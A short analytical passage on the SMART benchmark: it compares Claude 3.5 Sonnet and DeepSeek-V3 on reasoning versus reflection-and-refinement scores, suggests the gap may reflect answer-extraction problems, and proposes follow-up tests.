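The other useful design compares two models with opposite profiles. If a single ability determined two scores, and more of it never lowered either one, the model with more ability would do at least as well on both. SMART reports an apparent counterexample, in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat DeepSeek-V3 on reasoning, 80.9% to 65.3%, but lost on reflection and refinement, 33.1% to 68.7%. The models had almost the same final-answer accuracy (92.6% and 93.4%), and with 2,000 problems the gaps are far too large to be chance.

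The gap between Claude and DeepSeek in reflection and refinement may come from how final answers were extracted rather than from how well the models check solutions. Claude named the right type of error almost as often as DeepSeek (66% against 71%), but it repaired only 50% of the solutions it had diagnosed correctly, while DeepSeek repaired 97%. Claude solved 93% of the original problems, so it should be able to repair more than half of these solutions, and the extraction program may have missed many of its corrections. Claude's lead in reasoning could also reflect greater skill with solver code rather than better reasoning.

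Reading a sample of Claude's failed repairs would show whether they were really wrong. The next step would be to test both models on new problems, with a different answer format and a reasoning task that doesn't use solver code. If each model kept its lead, a difference in a single ability could not explain the result.
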